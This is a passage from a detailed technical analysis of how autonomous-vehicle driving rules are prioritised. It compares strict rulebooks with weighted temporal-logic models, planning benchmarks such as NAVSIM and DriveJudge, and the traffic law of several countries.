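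Merging rule 8 (driving on the correct side) and rule 10 (clearance on the right) into a weighted sum would allow this kind of trade-off in a rulebook. But only rules of equal rank can be merged safely, and rule 9 (clearance from parked cars) ranks between them. If the merged rule took rule 8's place, clearance on the right would outrank clearance from parked cars. If it took rule 10's place, clearance from parked cars would outrank driving on the correct side. Either way, some existing preferences would change, so the merge would revise the experts' priorities rather than safely refine them.

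Such a merger could still keep the collision rules strictly above the merged rules, and it might be less permissive than it sounds, because a clearance breach can't exceed the required distance. If that distance is one metre and crossing the centre line counts twice as much as an equal breach of clearance, avoiding a pass with no gap at all would justify going at most 50 cm over the line.

### Weights inside traffic rules

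Another approach puts the weights inside the rules. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "always stay at or below the speed limit" or "eventually stop before the sign". Each drive gets a robustness score, which is positive if the drive meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The size of the score is the margin by which the drive meets or misses the requirement. Two requirements joined by "and" get the smaller of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

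Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the margin of each part by a positive weight before taking the smaller or larger value. Suppose one drive meets two requirements with margins of 2 and 6, and a second drive meets them with margins of 3 and 3. Without weights, the second drive scores higher, 3 against 2. With weights of 4 and 1, the first drive scores higher, 6 against 3. A third drive, with margins of −1 and 9, breaks the first requirement and scores −4 with the same weights. No choice of positive weights can make its score positive, because a negative margin multiplied by a positive number stays negative.

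This is why Karagulle and colleagues could guarantee, in their 2023 pilot study, that learned preferences would never rank a rule-breaking drive above a rule-following one. They give the example of a rolling stop, which some drivers prefer even though it is illegal. If a participant chose a rolling stop, the method would not reproduce that choice but would fit as many of the participant's other choices as possible.

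The study had eight participants aged 25 to 35, six of them men. For each of two situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the team simulated 100 drives that obeyed the rule and formed 50 pairs of drives different enough to tell apart. Participants chose the drive they preferred in each pair. The team then trained a separate model for each person on 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

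Their simplest method was to try 1,000 random weight settings and keep the best. The table compares it with two standard methods that have no safety guarantee: a Bradley-Terry model based on features of each drive, and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between preferred and rejected drives.

| Method | Stop sign, test accuracy | Pedestrian crossing, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
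| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The guarantee therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though with eight people the small leads are weak evidence. A slower, gradient-based search for the weights reached 72.4% at the stop sign but was too slow to finish at the crossing.

In a separate safety test, the team gave the models pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. The weighted logic chose the rule-following drive every time, as its mathematics guarantees. After training only on lawful drives, the Bradley-Terry model chose the rule-following drive in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. Adding 50 pairs with a violation to the training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. The models were trained on one participant's judgments, so the exact percentages could easily differ for someone else. The general finding is more certain,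 because training only on lawful drives does not specifically teach a model to reject unlawful ones.

But the participants never had to choose between two breaches, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. If both drives break the formula, both scores are negative and the learned weights determine which drive ranks higher. Weights could rank the wrong-side-of-the-road pair as the crowd did. But if one formula contained both lane keeping and avoiding pedestrians, weights could also rank a collision as better than a slight lane departure. Almost every Reasonable Crowd clip breaks at least one rule, so the guarantee would rarely apply on that dataset. Protecting pedestrians where it doesn't apply would require a separate collision rule with strict priority over the weighted formula.

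*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) improved the search for weights. Random sampling can miss the best setting, and an exact search is hard because the weights multiply one another. The method first removes the parts of a formula that can't affect a drive's score under any weights. It then takes logarithms, which turn the products into sums. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which a solver can find a provably best answer given enough time. The method also accepts full rankings and demonstrations, whereas the pilot used only pairwise choices.

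They tested it on a simulated robot and on Formula 1 results, without new human judgments of driving. They learned weights from three past races at Monza and predicted the finishing order in 2025. Excluding cars that failed to start or finish, the new method ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the training races, against an average of 86.7% for random search. On the 2025 race it got 81.7%, slightly below random search's 82.5%. With those cars included, it did better than random search on the 2025 race, 85.3% against 78.8%. But when the team also removed lap times from the formula, the new method's accuracy fell from 90.2% in training to 64.7% on the 2025 race. So finding the best weights for past choices doesn't reliably improve predictions, and fitted priority orders have the same problem.

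The way a formula is written also limits which preferences its weights can express. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) consider two requirements joined by "and", and four drives that meet them with margins of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). They count seven of the 24 possible rankings that the weights can produce, but checking every ratio of the two weights gives six. None of these ranks the two most lopsided drives first and second. Writing the same formula twice with "or" in between makes all 24 rankings possible, while writing it twice with "and" adds none. All three versions permit the same driving, so an engineer choosing between them could unknowingly limit which preferences a car can learn.

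### Which rules should stay strict?

Accuracy on the Reasonable Crowd data doesn't settle the choice between strict priorities and weights. Logistic regression's overall accuracy falls between that of the 2021 rulebook with its decision tree and that of the untuned 2026 rulebook, and the spreads overlap. Logistic regression did better than the 2021 rulebook with its tree on pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed (90.4% against 86.8%, a gap of about 27 pairs), but slightly worse where the winning clip got at most 80% of the votes.

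We would expect this if people sometimes agree strongly that a small breach is better than a large one. But the spreads are around three points even in the top band, and logistic regression had learned from the crowd's labels while the experts had not. A fairer comparison would fit a strict order to the same training data.

Results from another of the 2021 models suggest that the size of a breach may not matter much on this dataset. Helou and colleagues trained a Bayesian network whose only input was which clip broke each rule more, not by how much. They report that the expert rulebook performed comparably to all the interpretable models they trained, including this network and logistic regression.

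The main argument for strict priority is therefore that nothing a car learns about lower rules can override the collision rules. A weighted model can penalize collisions very heavily, but someone has to choose or learn the weight, and this can go wrong, as it did in the fitted models that treated hitting a vehicle as worse than hitting a pedestrian. A strict order also makes a car's decision easier to explain after an accident, because a single rule determined it.

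Strict priority can give strange results even among the top rules. The experts ranked avoiding collisions with vehicles above staying in the drivable area and above keeping clear of pedestrians. Under that order, tapping a parked car's bumper at walking pace is worse than driving along the sidewalk and missing a pedestrian by a few centimetres, and few people would agree with that. The rule that deserves absolute priority is probably narrower than "no collisions", perhaps "do not injure anyone".

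Helou and colleagues suggest developing hybrids of hierarchical and more flexible models. One version would keep a short strict list for harm to people and use weights or thresholds for everything below it. Some benchmark scores get a similar effect by multiplying certain metrics and averaging the rest. The hybrid would keep the most important guarantee and still let a car cross a line by 20 cm to give another vehicle room. The trade-offs would also be open to inspection, since a regulator can judge whether 40 cm of clearance justifies going 20 cm over the line. The crowd's votes could help set those trade-offs, but they are of little help in deciding which rules belong on the strict list, because so few of the clips involve anyone getting hurt.

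## Do priorities obtained in different ways agree with each other?

Two rulebooks can agree on the order of their rules, on which clip is better, or on the rule that decides between two clips. If they have identical violation scores and the same total order, they will also agree on the better clip and the deciding rule. But real rulebooks also define and score their rules differently, and two rulebooks with different orders can still pick the same clips nearly every time. Accuracy on crowd labels only measures how often a rulebook picks the clip the crowd chose.

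### Comparing two orders

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how similar two orders are. Take every possible pair of rules, count the pairs that both orders rank the same way, subtract the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and divide by the total:

τ = (same − opposite) / total

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For clearance (C), lane keeping (L) and the speed limit (V), the orders C, L, V and C, V, L both rank C above L and C above V but disagree about L and V, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If an order leaves some rules unranked, the simplest solution is to count only the pairs that both orders rank.

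Tau gives every pair of rules the same weight. In an order of 14 rules, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers tau from 1 to 0.98. In the 2021 experts' rulebook, swapping the top two would rank hitting a vehicle as worse than hitting a pedestrian, while swapping the bottom two would only rank leaving the lane as worse than speeding.

Tau also doesn't account for how often the rules conflict in the data. Suppose that in 100 clip pairs, C conflicts with L in 60, C with V in 38, and L with V in only two. The orders C, L, V and C, V, L then lead to the same choice in 98 of the 100 pairs, even though the tau between them is only 0.33. Conversely, if two neighbouring rules in a 14-rule order conflict in a third of all clip pairs, swapping them could change a third of the choices, even though the tau between the old and new orders would be 0.98.

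Two priority orders can also choose the same clip for different reasons. If one clip does better than another on both clearance and lane keeping, it wins whichever of the two rules ranks higher, but the order determines which rule decides the comparison. This should be common in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, where the average clip breaks four rules.

### Where the two expert orders differ

The 2021 experts mostly ranked individual rules, while Chang and colleagues ranked groups. The table compares five kinds of rule, using the default order of groups from 2026.

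| Rule | Position in 2021 (of 14) | Group in 2026 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 1 and 2 | 1, safety-critical |
| Stay in the drivable area | 3 | 2, road compliance |
| Keep clear of pedestrians | 4 and 5 | 3, safety-enhancing |
| Drive on the correct side of the road | 8 | 2, road compliance |
| Stay in lane | 14 | Probably 4, social interpretability |

These placements follow from how Chang and colleagues describe and use the groups. For example, they say an ambulance might put progress above road compliance by driving against the flow of traffic, so driving on the correct side belongs to the road-compliance group. Lane keeping's place has to be inferred from the scenario with approaching pedestrians, where the default order favoured a lane change until social interpretability was moved above the safety-enhancing group. Lane keeping must therefore rank below pedestrian clearance,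 most likely in the social-interpretability group.

The five rows make ten pairs. The two orders agree on eight and disagree on one. The remaining pair, the drivable area and the correct side of the road, falls within a single 2026 group. Over the nine pairs that both orders clearly rank, tau is (8 − 1) / 9, or 0.78.

The disagreement is over whether pedestrian clearance takes priority over staying on the correct side of the road. Suppose someone is walking along the edge of a narrow two-way road with no oncoming traffic. The car can stay on its own side and pass too close, or it can move over the centre line and leave enough room. It would move over under the 2021 order but stay on its side under the 2026 default. Most drivers would probably move over. Chang and colleagues call their order a reference baseline that users should adapt, so they may not intend it for this road, but an engineer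 who used it unchanged would get a car that passes too close to the pedestrian.

There may be a second reversal. In 2021, slowing down for a pedestrian in the car's path also outranked driving on the correct side. In 2026, slowing down can take priority only if it counts as a safety-critical rule.

Despite these differences, the two rulebooks have similar accuracy on the crowd labels. Of the 1,682 pairs, the 2021 rulebook with its decision tree gets about 363 wrong, and the 2026 default gets about 320 wrong. With these error counts, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 59% to 97% of the pairs, assuming each picks a clip in every pair. They disagree where one is right and the other is wrong, which would be about 43 pairs if the 2021 rulebook gets wrong every pair that the 2026 default does, and about 683 if they share no mistakes.

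The reversal probably affects few of these pairs, because close passes of pedestrians are uncommon in the dataset. It matters only if one clip does worse on pedestrian clearance, the other does worse on the correct side, and the two don't differ on any higher rule. Anyone with the dataset could count the pairs that meet these conditions, and those pairs would be more informative about this priority than the overall accuracies.

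Agreement between the two expert orders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2026 team drew on the 2021 rules when compiling its own. The orders can share mistakes. Both rank pedestrian clearance above lane keeping, so if both required a similar distance from pedestrians, both would favour the lane change that all 14 annotators rejected in the 2021 roadside pair.

### Same choice, different decisive rule

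Chang and colleagues tested how much the formulas used to score the rules matter by changing one formula at a time while keeping the priorities fixed. They counted how often the rulebook's choice changed and how often the decisive rule changed.

| Change | Accuracy | Choices changed | Decisive rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | | |
| Add up clearance breaches over the whole clip | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
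| Classify nearby vehicles by the car's heading | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Judge the side of the road by the car's centre | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The figures for the summed clearance score conflict with the 70.8% accuracy and 292 changed choices quoted in the earlier comparison of the two expert rulebooks. In the table, which comes from the paper, no change moves accuracy by more than about two percentage points, so the earlier figures are not reliable evidence that changing formulas alone can cause a large drop in accuracy.

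The small effect on decisive rules makes sense for the summed score because, like the default score for a clip's worst moment, it is zero when the clip keeps a rule and positive when it doesn't. Both scores therefore register violations of the same clearance rules, but they can differ on which clip has the lower score. For example, one clip might pass very close to a van for an instant, while another passes slightly too close to a whole row of cars. The first has the worse moment, but the second may have the larger sum. The same rule then decides the pair in favor of the other clip, which must have happened in at least five of the six changed choices.

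Classifying vehicles by heading has almost the opposite effect. The default uses the ego vehicle's future path to decide whether another vehicle is in front of it, on its left or on its right. The alternative uses the direction the ego vehicle is pointing. The two differ on a left-hand bend, for example, where a car parked on the outside may be straight ahead of the bonnet but to the right of the path the ego vehicle will follow. With the new classification, the decisive rule changed in 251 pairs but the choice changed in only 23. So in at least 228 pairs, or 14% of the dataset, the rulebook chose the same clip because of a different rule.

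Some of those 228 changes may do little more than rename the same problem. If the ego vehicle drives too close to that parked car, a person would have the same complaint whether the breach is called "front clearance" or "right clearance". The third variant changes more, because once the rule ignores a small incursion onto the wrong side of the road, another rule, such as clearance or lane keeping, has to decide the pair. The decisive rule changed in 171 pairs and the choice in 69, so at least 102 pairs kept the same choice but had a different decisive rule.

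This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a fitted order as a list of people's reasons. A vote doesn't show which rule mattered, so a search will attribute it to whichever rules the formulas make available. If front clearance ranks high, people may care about the space in front of a car, or the formula may count many vehicles as being in front. Grouping rules helps when both candidates are in the same group, since the search then can't rank one above the other.

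It also weakens an advantage of strict priorities, which is that a car can explain its decision by naming a single rule. The explanation will correctly describe the calculation. But a small change to a formula could produce a different explanation for the same manoeuvre, so a court or regulator shouldn't treat the named rule as the only reason the manoeuvre was better.

### Pedestrians who walk towards the car

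The scenario with several approaching pedestrians shows why the reason for a preference matters. Chang and colleagues reproduced the preference for holding course by ranking predictability above pedestrian clearance, but a clearance score that accounts for who caused the breach could also reproduce it.

Suppose the rule requires a gap of 1.5 metres. The ego vehicle holds its course, and the pedestrians walk 1.2 metres towards it. The gap shrinks to 0.9 metres, so the ordinary clearance score is 0.6. If the pedestrians had stood still, the gap would have been 2.1 metres, so a score that counted only breaches caused by the ego vehicle would be zero. A clip with a sudden lane change would also score zero. The two clips would then tie on clearance, and the lane-keeping rule would break the tie in favour of holding the course, without any change to the priorities.

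Both repairs match the vote, but they lead to different behaviour in other situations. Suppose a pedestrian is standing still, 0.9 metres from the path the car would follow in its lane. Under the swapped priorities, the car should stay in its lane and pass too close. Under the responsibility-based score, the car is responsible for the breach, so it should move over. We can't infer which behaviour people would want from a vote about approaching pedestrians.

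The responsibility-based score seems the better fix here, but it could lead a car to ignore a child running towards the road because the child is causing the problem. The rule against collisions would still apply, but it scores only actual contact, so something else must reward the car for slowing down early. The rule about slowing for people in the car's path could do this if it applies regardless of who is responsible.

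The videos may also have made holding course look safer than it was. Real pedestrians usually stop when they see a car coming, and annotators may have assumed that the ones in the videos would too. A sudden swerve is harder for a pedestrian to anticipate. If the annotators reasoned this way, they cared about predictability, and the swapped priorities would be closer to their reasons after all.

### The NAVSIM score

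Responsibility already appears in NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planning software on recordings of real driving. The software proposes a path, typically for the next four seconds, and the benchmark scores the path with a set of rules. Collisions lower the score only if they are the ego vehicle's fault.

NAVSIM's extended score combines nine numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give the formula, which multiplies four penalties by a weighted average of five other scores:

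score = *p₁p₂p₃p₄* × (*w₁s₁* + … + *w₅s₅*) / (*w₁* + … + *w₅*)

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic, and disobeying traffic lights. The averaged scores cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

This is in effect a ranking with two levels. If any penalty is zero, the whole score is zero, even with perfect comfort and progress. At the lower level, a gain on one rule can offset a loss on another. Unlike a rulebook, the formula can't rank two drives that both score zero, so a drive that hits a pedestrian can tie with one that goes the wrong way down a road.

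NAVSIM can also serve as a third expert opinion about priorities. Like both rulebooks, it ranks collisions and leaving the drivable area above lane keeping. It puts driving in the right direction on the same level as collisions, whereas the 2021 experts ranked it eighth. Of the rules that all three share, the specialists differ most on this one.

The stationary-vehicle example shows how the averaged part works. The car can either nudge out of its lane to get past the vehicle or stay in its lane and make less progress. For simplicity, the example gives all five averaged scores equal weight, though the weights in NAVSIM may differ.

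| Path | Time to collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Comfort (two scores) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge past | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.78 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.90 |

Staying in lane wins easily because the lane-keeping score is all or nothing. It falls to zero when the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, whether it is passing an obstacle or drifting for no reason.

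Progress has a similar weakness. The benchmark divides the distance the car covers by the distance a reference planner would cover, and caps the result at 1. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results for the original NAVSIM score, which has no lane-keeping term. The human driver scores 94.8 out of 100 overall, with 87.5 on progress and perfect or nearly perfect marks on everything else. Losing 12.5 points on progress therefore lowers the overall score by about 5.2 points, which implies that progress makes up about 42% of the weighted average. Human drivers fall short of a perfect score mainly because they drove less far than the planner would have.

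### Lane keeping, progress and one expert's judgment

Song and colleagues argue that if NAVSIM's extended score matched expert judgment, the trained drivers in its recordings should get perfect scores. On the test recordings, the drivers average 0.90 overall and 0.87 on both lane keeping and progress, while their scores for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction round to 1. This suggests a problem with the rules, although trained drivers can also make mistakes.

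The team therefore collected situations in which the human driver had scored badly on lane keeping or progress. Each pair in their dataset consists of the driver's actual path and an alternative from a large library. The dataset has 5,730 pairs, including 1,166 in the test set.

In the lane-and-progress pairs, one path leaves the lane and the other makes less progress. The path that leaves the lane is sometimes the human driver's and sometimes the alternative. In the progress-only pairs, the human driver is slower, and both paths have perfect scores on everything else.

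| Test pairs | Total | Human driver's path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane and progress | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |

According to Song and colleagues, the human path nearly always won in the lane-and-progress pairs, both when the driver left the lane to keep moving and when the driver stayed in lane and made less progress. Any fixed order of the two rules would get one of these two kinds of pair wrong. The pairs where the driver left the lane are also evidence against always putting progress near the bottom, as the 2026 default does, because that order would make the car stay in its lane every time.

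NAVSIM's score agreed with only 41.4% of the test labels, which is worse than guessing. The team chose pairs where they expected the score to fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it is wrong on ordinary drives. In the progress-only pairs, for example, the faster path always gets the higher score, so the score is wrong on all 304 pairs where the slower path was preferred.

The labels warrant even more caution. One person, the paper's main author, labelled the whole test set, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between annotators. The training set has no direct human labels. For its 2,626 lane-and-progress pairs, the team assumed that the human driver's path was better. They labelled the other 1,938 pairs using GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, with instructions condensed from the main author's guideline. GPT-5 matched that author's labels on 82%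 of the progress-only test pairs. Its labels therefore extend one person's guideline to more pairs rather than adding an independent judgment.

The team then trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to choose between the two paths. It matched 76.0% of the test labels, slightly fewer than the 78.2% (912 of 1,166) that always choosing the human driver's path would match. The model isn't told which path is the human's, so it can't simply apply that rule. But more than half of its training labels amount to "the human driver was right", so it could have learned to recognize paths that look human without learning when a car should leave its lane.

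### Switching rules off

*DriveJudge* instead uses a vision-language model to select which of seven rules should count in a scene, then scores the drive on those rules with the ordinary formulas. Switching off a penalty sets it to 1, so it has no effect, while an averaged rule that is switched off is left out of the average. In the table above, switching off lane keeping raises the nudge's average from 0.78 to 0.975, while staying in lane gets 0.875, so the nudge now wins.

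The data behind it are closer to real human judgments. They come from moments in a large collection of recorded drives when the human driver scored badly on NAVSIM's rules. Annotators said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances and briefly explained why. Although the 33,577 two-second samples were selected for their low scores, the annotators judged only 15.3% of them unreasonable.

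The examples are particularly useful for the rule about staying on the correct side of the road. Annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. They rejected one that cut through the opposite lane on a left turn, and another that stayed in the opposite lane too long. A rule that measures only time and area on the wrong side would score the pass and the left turn the same if both measurements were equal.

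On 1,083 test samples, guessing would score a reasonable drive above an unreasonable one 50% of the time. NAVSIM's extended score did so 57.7% of the time, and the larger version of the new method 78.9%. The smaller version reached 78.0%, compared with 68.7% for a trained model that scored drives directly without the rules. So the rules contribute something the model doesn't get from the images alone.

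This may be weaker support than it seems for Chang and colleagues' claim that priorities depend on context, even though it comes from a separate test set. The researchers inferred the training labels for switching rules off from annotators' judgments of drives, not of context. If annotators called a drive reasonable and it scored badly on some rule, the researchers assumed that the rule was irrelevant there. If annotators called a drive unreasonable, every rule stayed on. The model's input also includes the path that the car is about to take, so it could learn to recognize a good drive and switch off whatever rules that drive breaks, without assessing whether the situation makes those rules irrelevant.

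The formula also lets the model switch off the collision rule like any other, which a rulebook with collisions fixed at the top doesn't allow. The model is instructed that collisions should always matter when other road users are visible, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

### What happened to the slower drives?

*DriveJudge* also tests its method on Song and colleagues' pairs, after removing those it treats as ambiguous. The larger version of the method matched 82.8% of the remaining labels, compared with 76.3% for the model Song and colleagues trained. *DriveJudge* says the labels came from GPT-4 with human checks, but Song and colleagues say their main author labelled the whole test set. Song and colleagues' account is more likely to be right because it is first-hand.

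The published numbers also allow a check on the filtering, which reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. One baseline picks whichever path is closer to the human driver's, and since every pair includes the human path, it always picks that one. It was right on 70.53% of the pairs left after filtering, so the human path was preferred in 608 of the 862. Before filtering, it was preferred in 912. Both this count and the total fell by 304, so the human path must have been preferred in every removed pair.

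There were also exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the slower human path was preferred. If the filter removed those pairs, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair. The results for NAVSIM's score fit this explanation, because it was right on about 483 pairs before filtering and 487 afterwards, as we'd expect if the filter removed only pairs that the score had got wrong.

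According to the paper, many ambiguous pairs differed only in small amounts of progress, such as creeping forward instead of standing still, and it's reasonable to leave those out. But if every preference for the slower path were removed, the test couldn't show whether a method recognizes justified caution when progress is the only difference. The 82.8% then wouldn't measure whether people sometimes rank something above progress in those situations.

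### Agreement about planners, and other comparisons

Two scoring methods can rank planners almost identically even if they disagree about difficult drives. *DriveJudge* gives results for eight planners under both its own score and NAVSIM's. The two scores put 27 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order, from which we calculate a Kendall's tau of 26/28, or 0.93. The scores treat a justified lane departure very differently, but most of the recordings in the benchmark presumably don't contain one.

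Even so, the choice of benchmark can affect how developers train a car. Kirby and colleagues trained their planner to aim further ahead along the human driver's path. This raised its score on the original NAVSIM benchmark from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered its score on the newer, extended version from 39.4 to 37.8. They explain that the original benchmark rewards progress over comfort, while the newer one includes situations that call for more cautious driving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priorities, because the scenes and the scoring both differ and the newer test used only seven scenes.

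Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has another source of human judgments. According to Song and colleagues, expert raters provide three reference paths for a scene, each with a score, and a new path is scored according to the closest reference. There is no public explanation of what separates a 7 from an 8, but the order of the three paths may be enough for comparing priorities. Researchers could treat each scene as three pairs and check how often a rulebook ranks the higher-rated path first. Because the ratings come from experts looking at real scenes, they would be a useful check on votes about simulated videos.

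None of this compares two independently fitted hierarchies. Helou and colleagues didn't fit one, and Chang and colleagues fitted a separate order to each scenario but describe the resulting change for only one scenario. Researchers could make a first comparison with the existing votes by dividing the scenarios into three parts, fitting one order to the first part and another to the second, and applying both to the third. Tau would show whether the orders were similar, and the third part would show how often they led to the same choice of clip and the same decisive rule. If the orders differed but the choices matched, the data would be too weak to determine which rules people put first, though either order might still predict their votes well enough.

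## Do the priorities agree with traffic law?

Traffic law contains fewer priorities than a rulebook. It ranks some kinds of instruction, for example by putting a police officer's hand signal above a red light, but rarely ranks one driving duty above another. Where two duties could conflict, legislators usually write an exception into one of them. If they haven't, a court may excuse a driver who broke a rule to prevent something worse.

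A ranking, an exception and a defence can each justify crossing a white line, but they differ in what driving they permit. A ranking applies whenever the two rules conflict. An exception applies only in the circumstances listed in the rule. A defence such as necessity leaves the rule in force and protects a particular driver from punishment after the event.

### What the law does rank

The clearest ranking is in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Under Articles 5 and 6, the directions of an officer controlling traffic take precedence over lights, signs, road markings and the general rules of the road. So a car at a red light should go if an officer waves it on. Lights, in turn, take precedence over signs that regulate priority, such as a give-way sign. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, but California law has the same result through an exception.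 Section 21462 of its Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey traffic signals unless an officer directs otherwise.

This order ranks instructions by their source, so it doesn't help decide between clearance and lane keeping when no officer, light or sign is involved.

German law comes closer to a rulebook. Since 2021, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering human lives, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics, such as age.

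Legislators set this priority, as Censi and colleagues hoped they would. But it differs from the top of the 2021 experts' list, which ranks every collision with a pedestrian as worse than every collision with a vehicle. If the vehicle is parked and empty, the German rule leads to the same choice, because hitting it damages only property. If there is a family inside and the impact would be severe, lives are at risk either way, and the Act doesn't put the pedestrian first, though it may not forbid doing so, since being on foot is arguably not a personal characteristic.

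The UK Highway Code has a "hierarchy of road users" that ranks people by responsibility rather than ranking rules. Rule H1, added in 2022, gives the greatest responsibility for reducing danger to the people who could do the most harm, so a lorry driver has more responsibility than a cyclist, and a cyclist has more than a pedestrian. The hierarchy doesn't place a rule about pedestrians above a rule about lanes.

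Rule H2 is more specific, in that drivers must give way to people on a zebra crossing and should give way to people waiting to cross a side road that the driver is turning into. In the Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement. Ignoring a "should" isn't an offence in itself, though a court can use it as evidence of bad driving.

### Exceptions

Highway Code Rule 129 forbids drivers to cross a double white line when the nearer line is solid. The rule allows a driver to cross to enter a side road or premises if it is safe. If the road is clear, a driver may also cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The underlying regulations also allow crossing to avoid an accident.

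Suppose a car on such a road comes up behind a van. It could pass inside the line but too close, or cross the line and leave enough room. A rulebook that puts clearance above line keeping ranks crossing higher, whether the van is parked or moving at 15 mph. With the opposite priority, squeezing past ranks higher in both cases. The lawful course is to cross for the parked van if the road is clear, and to stay behind the moving one.

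Neither order of the two rules reproduces this exception. The designer has to write it into the violation score, so that crossing scores zero when the vehicle ahead is stationary and the road is clear. The car can then pass the parked van without breaking either rule, so the priority between them no longer matters there.

Censi and colleagues use a ranking for a similar case. Their car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and can avoid a collision only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. The British exception for avoiding an accident also allows this. But a rulebook that relied on the ranking alone would still record a breach of the line rule, while under the exception there is none.

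Some exceptions depend on who is driving. British speed limits don't apply to police, fire and ambulance vehicles when keeping to the limit would hinder their work, though their drivers must still drive carefully. In their ambulance example, Chang and colleagues move progress above the whole road-compliance group, whereas the law exempts ambulances only from specific rules.

Section 21760 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to leave at least three feet of clearance when passing a cyclist. If traffic or road conditions make that impossible, the driver must slow to a reasonable speed and pass only when doing so won't endanger the cyclist. Like a good violation score, the rule guides drivers who can't meet the main requirement.

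### Defences

A legal defence is harder to turn into a priority. Under section 16 of the German Act on Regulatory Offences, a person who commits an offence to avert an immediate danger doesn't act unlawfully if there was no other way to avert it, the protected interest substantially outweighs the one harmed, and the act is an appropriate way to do so.

This test weighs the particular interests at stake, including how serious the danger is. It is closer to a model with weights than to a strict order.

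The equivalent defence in England, "duress of circumstances", is narrower. It requires a threat of death or serious injury and a reasonable, proportionate response. It might cover swerving over a solid line to avoid a child, but it wouldn't cover crossing the line to give a parked car another half metre. The parked-vehicle exception in Rule 129 may make the latter lawful anyway.

Neither defence works well as an instruction for a car, because a court applies it afterwards to the facts of one case. A designer who ranks collision avoidance above every road marking is predicting what a court would excuse. That prediction is reliable for a serious collision, but much less so for a choice between scraping a wing mirror and driving on the wrong side of the road.

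### Where the law gives no order

Legislators can leave most duties unranked because a driver can usually keep all of them by slowing down or waiting. The Vienna Convention, the German Act and the Highway Code have no general ranking of the speed limit against lane keeping, and a driver is expected to obey both. These texts also don't rank clearance from a parked car against clearance from a moving one, as the 2021 experts had to.

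The German Act explicitly requires an autonomous vehicle to wait if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, which normally means stopping safely. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one.

This conflicts with the rulebook in Censi and colleagues' obstacle example, which ranks stopping behind the stationary vehicle last, whichever of lane keeping and clearance has the higher priority. The conflict should be rare, since German law normally lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle after giving way to oncoming traffic. But where a solid line or some other prohibition makes every way past illegal, the rulebook still has the car pass, although the Act requires it to stop and ask.

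British law gives less guidance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore doesn't require perfect obedience, but it also doesn't specify which infractions are least bad.

The Act instead requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the Department for Transport called for evidence on what the principles should contain, and planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. The statement could bring an official order of priorities into British law, but the Act doesn't require it to.

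### Five conflicts

The table compares legal positions with the two expert orders and the votes. The 2026 column gives Chang and colleagues' default order of groups. It doesn't include a fitted order, because nobody has published one for these conflicts as a whole.

| Conflict | Legal position | 2021 experts | 2026 default | Crowd evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle | Germany: human life before property, with no weighing of lives by personal characteristics | Avoid the pedestrian first | Both in the top group; pedestrians may come first within it | 29 of 34 preferred hitting the vehicle, in one pair |
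| Wrong side of the road or too little clearance | UK: drivers may move over to pass parked vehicles or pedestrians in the road | Correct side ranks below pedestrian clearance and above vehicle clearance | Correct side first | All 14 preferred a slight incursion to a very close pass of a vehicle, in one pair |
| Crossing a lane line or too little clearance | California: leave the lane only when reasonably safe. UK: listed exceptions for solid double lines | Clearance first, except that front clearance is unranked | Pedestrian clearance first | All 14 preferred staying in lane and passing closer to a pedestrian off the road, in one pair |
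| Speed limit or another rule | UK: the limit is a maximum, with exemptions for emergency vehicles | Above lane keeping, unranked against front clearance, below the rest | Probably in the third of five groups | Not tested separately |
| Traffic signal or officer | Vienna Convention: officer first | No rule for either | No rule for either | Not tested |

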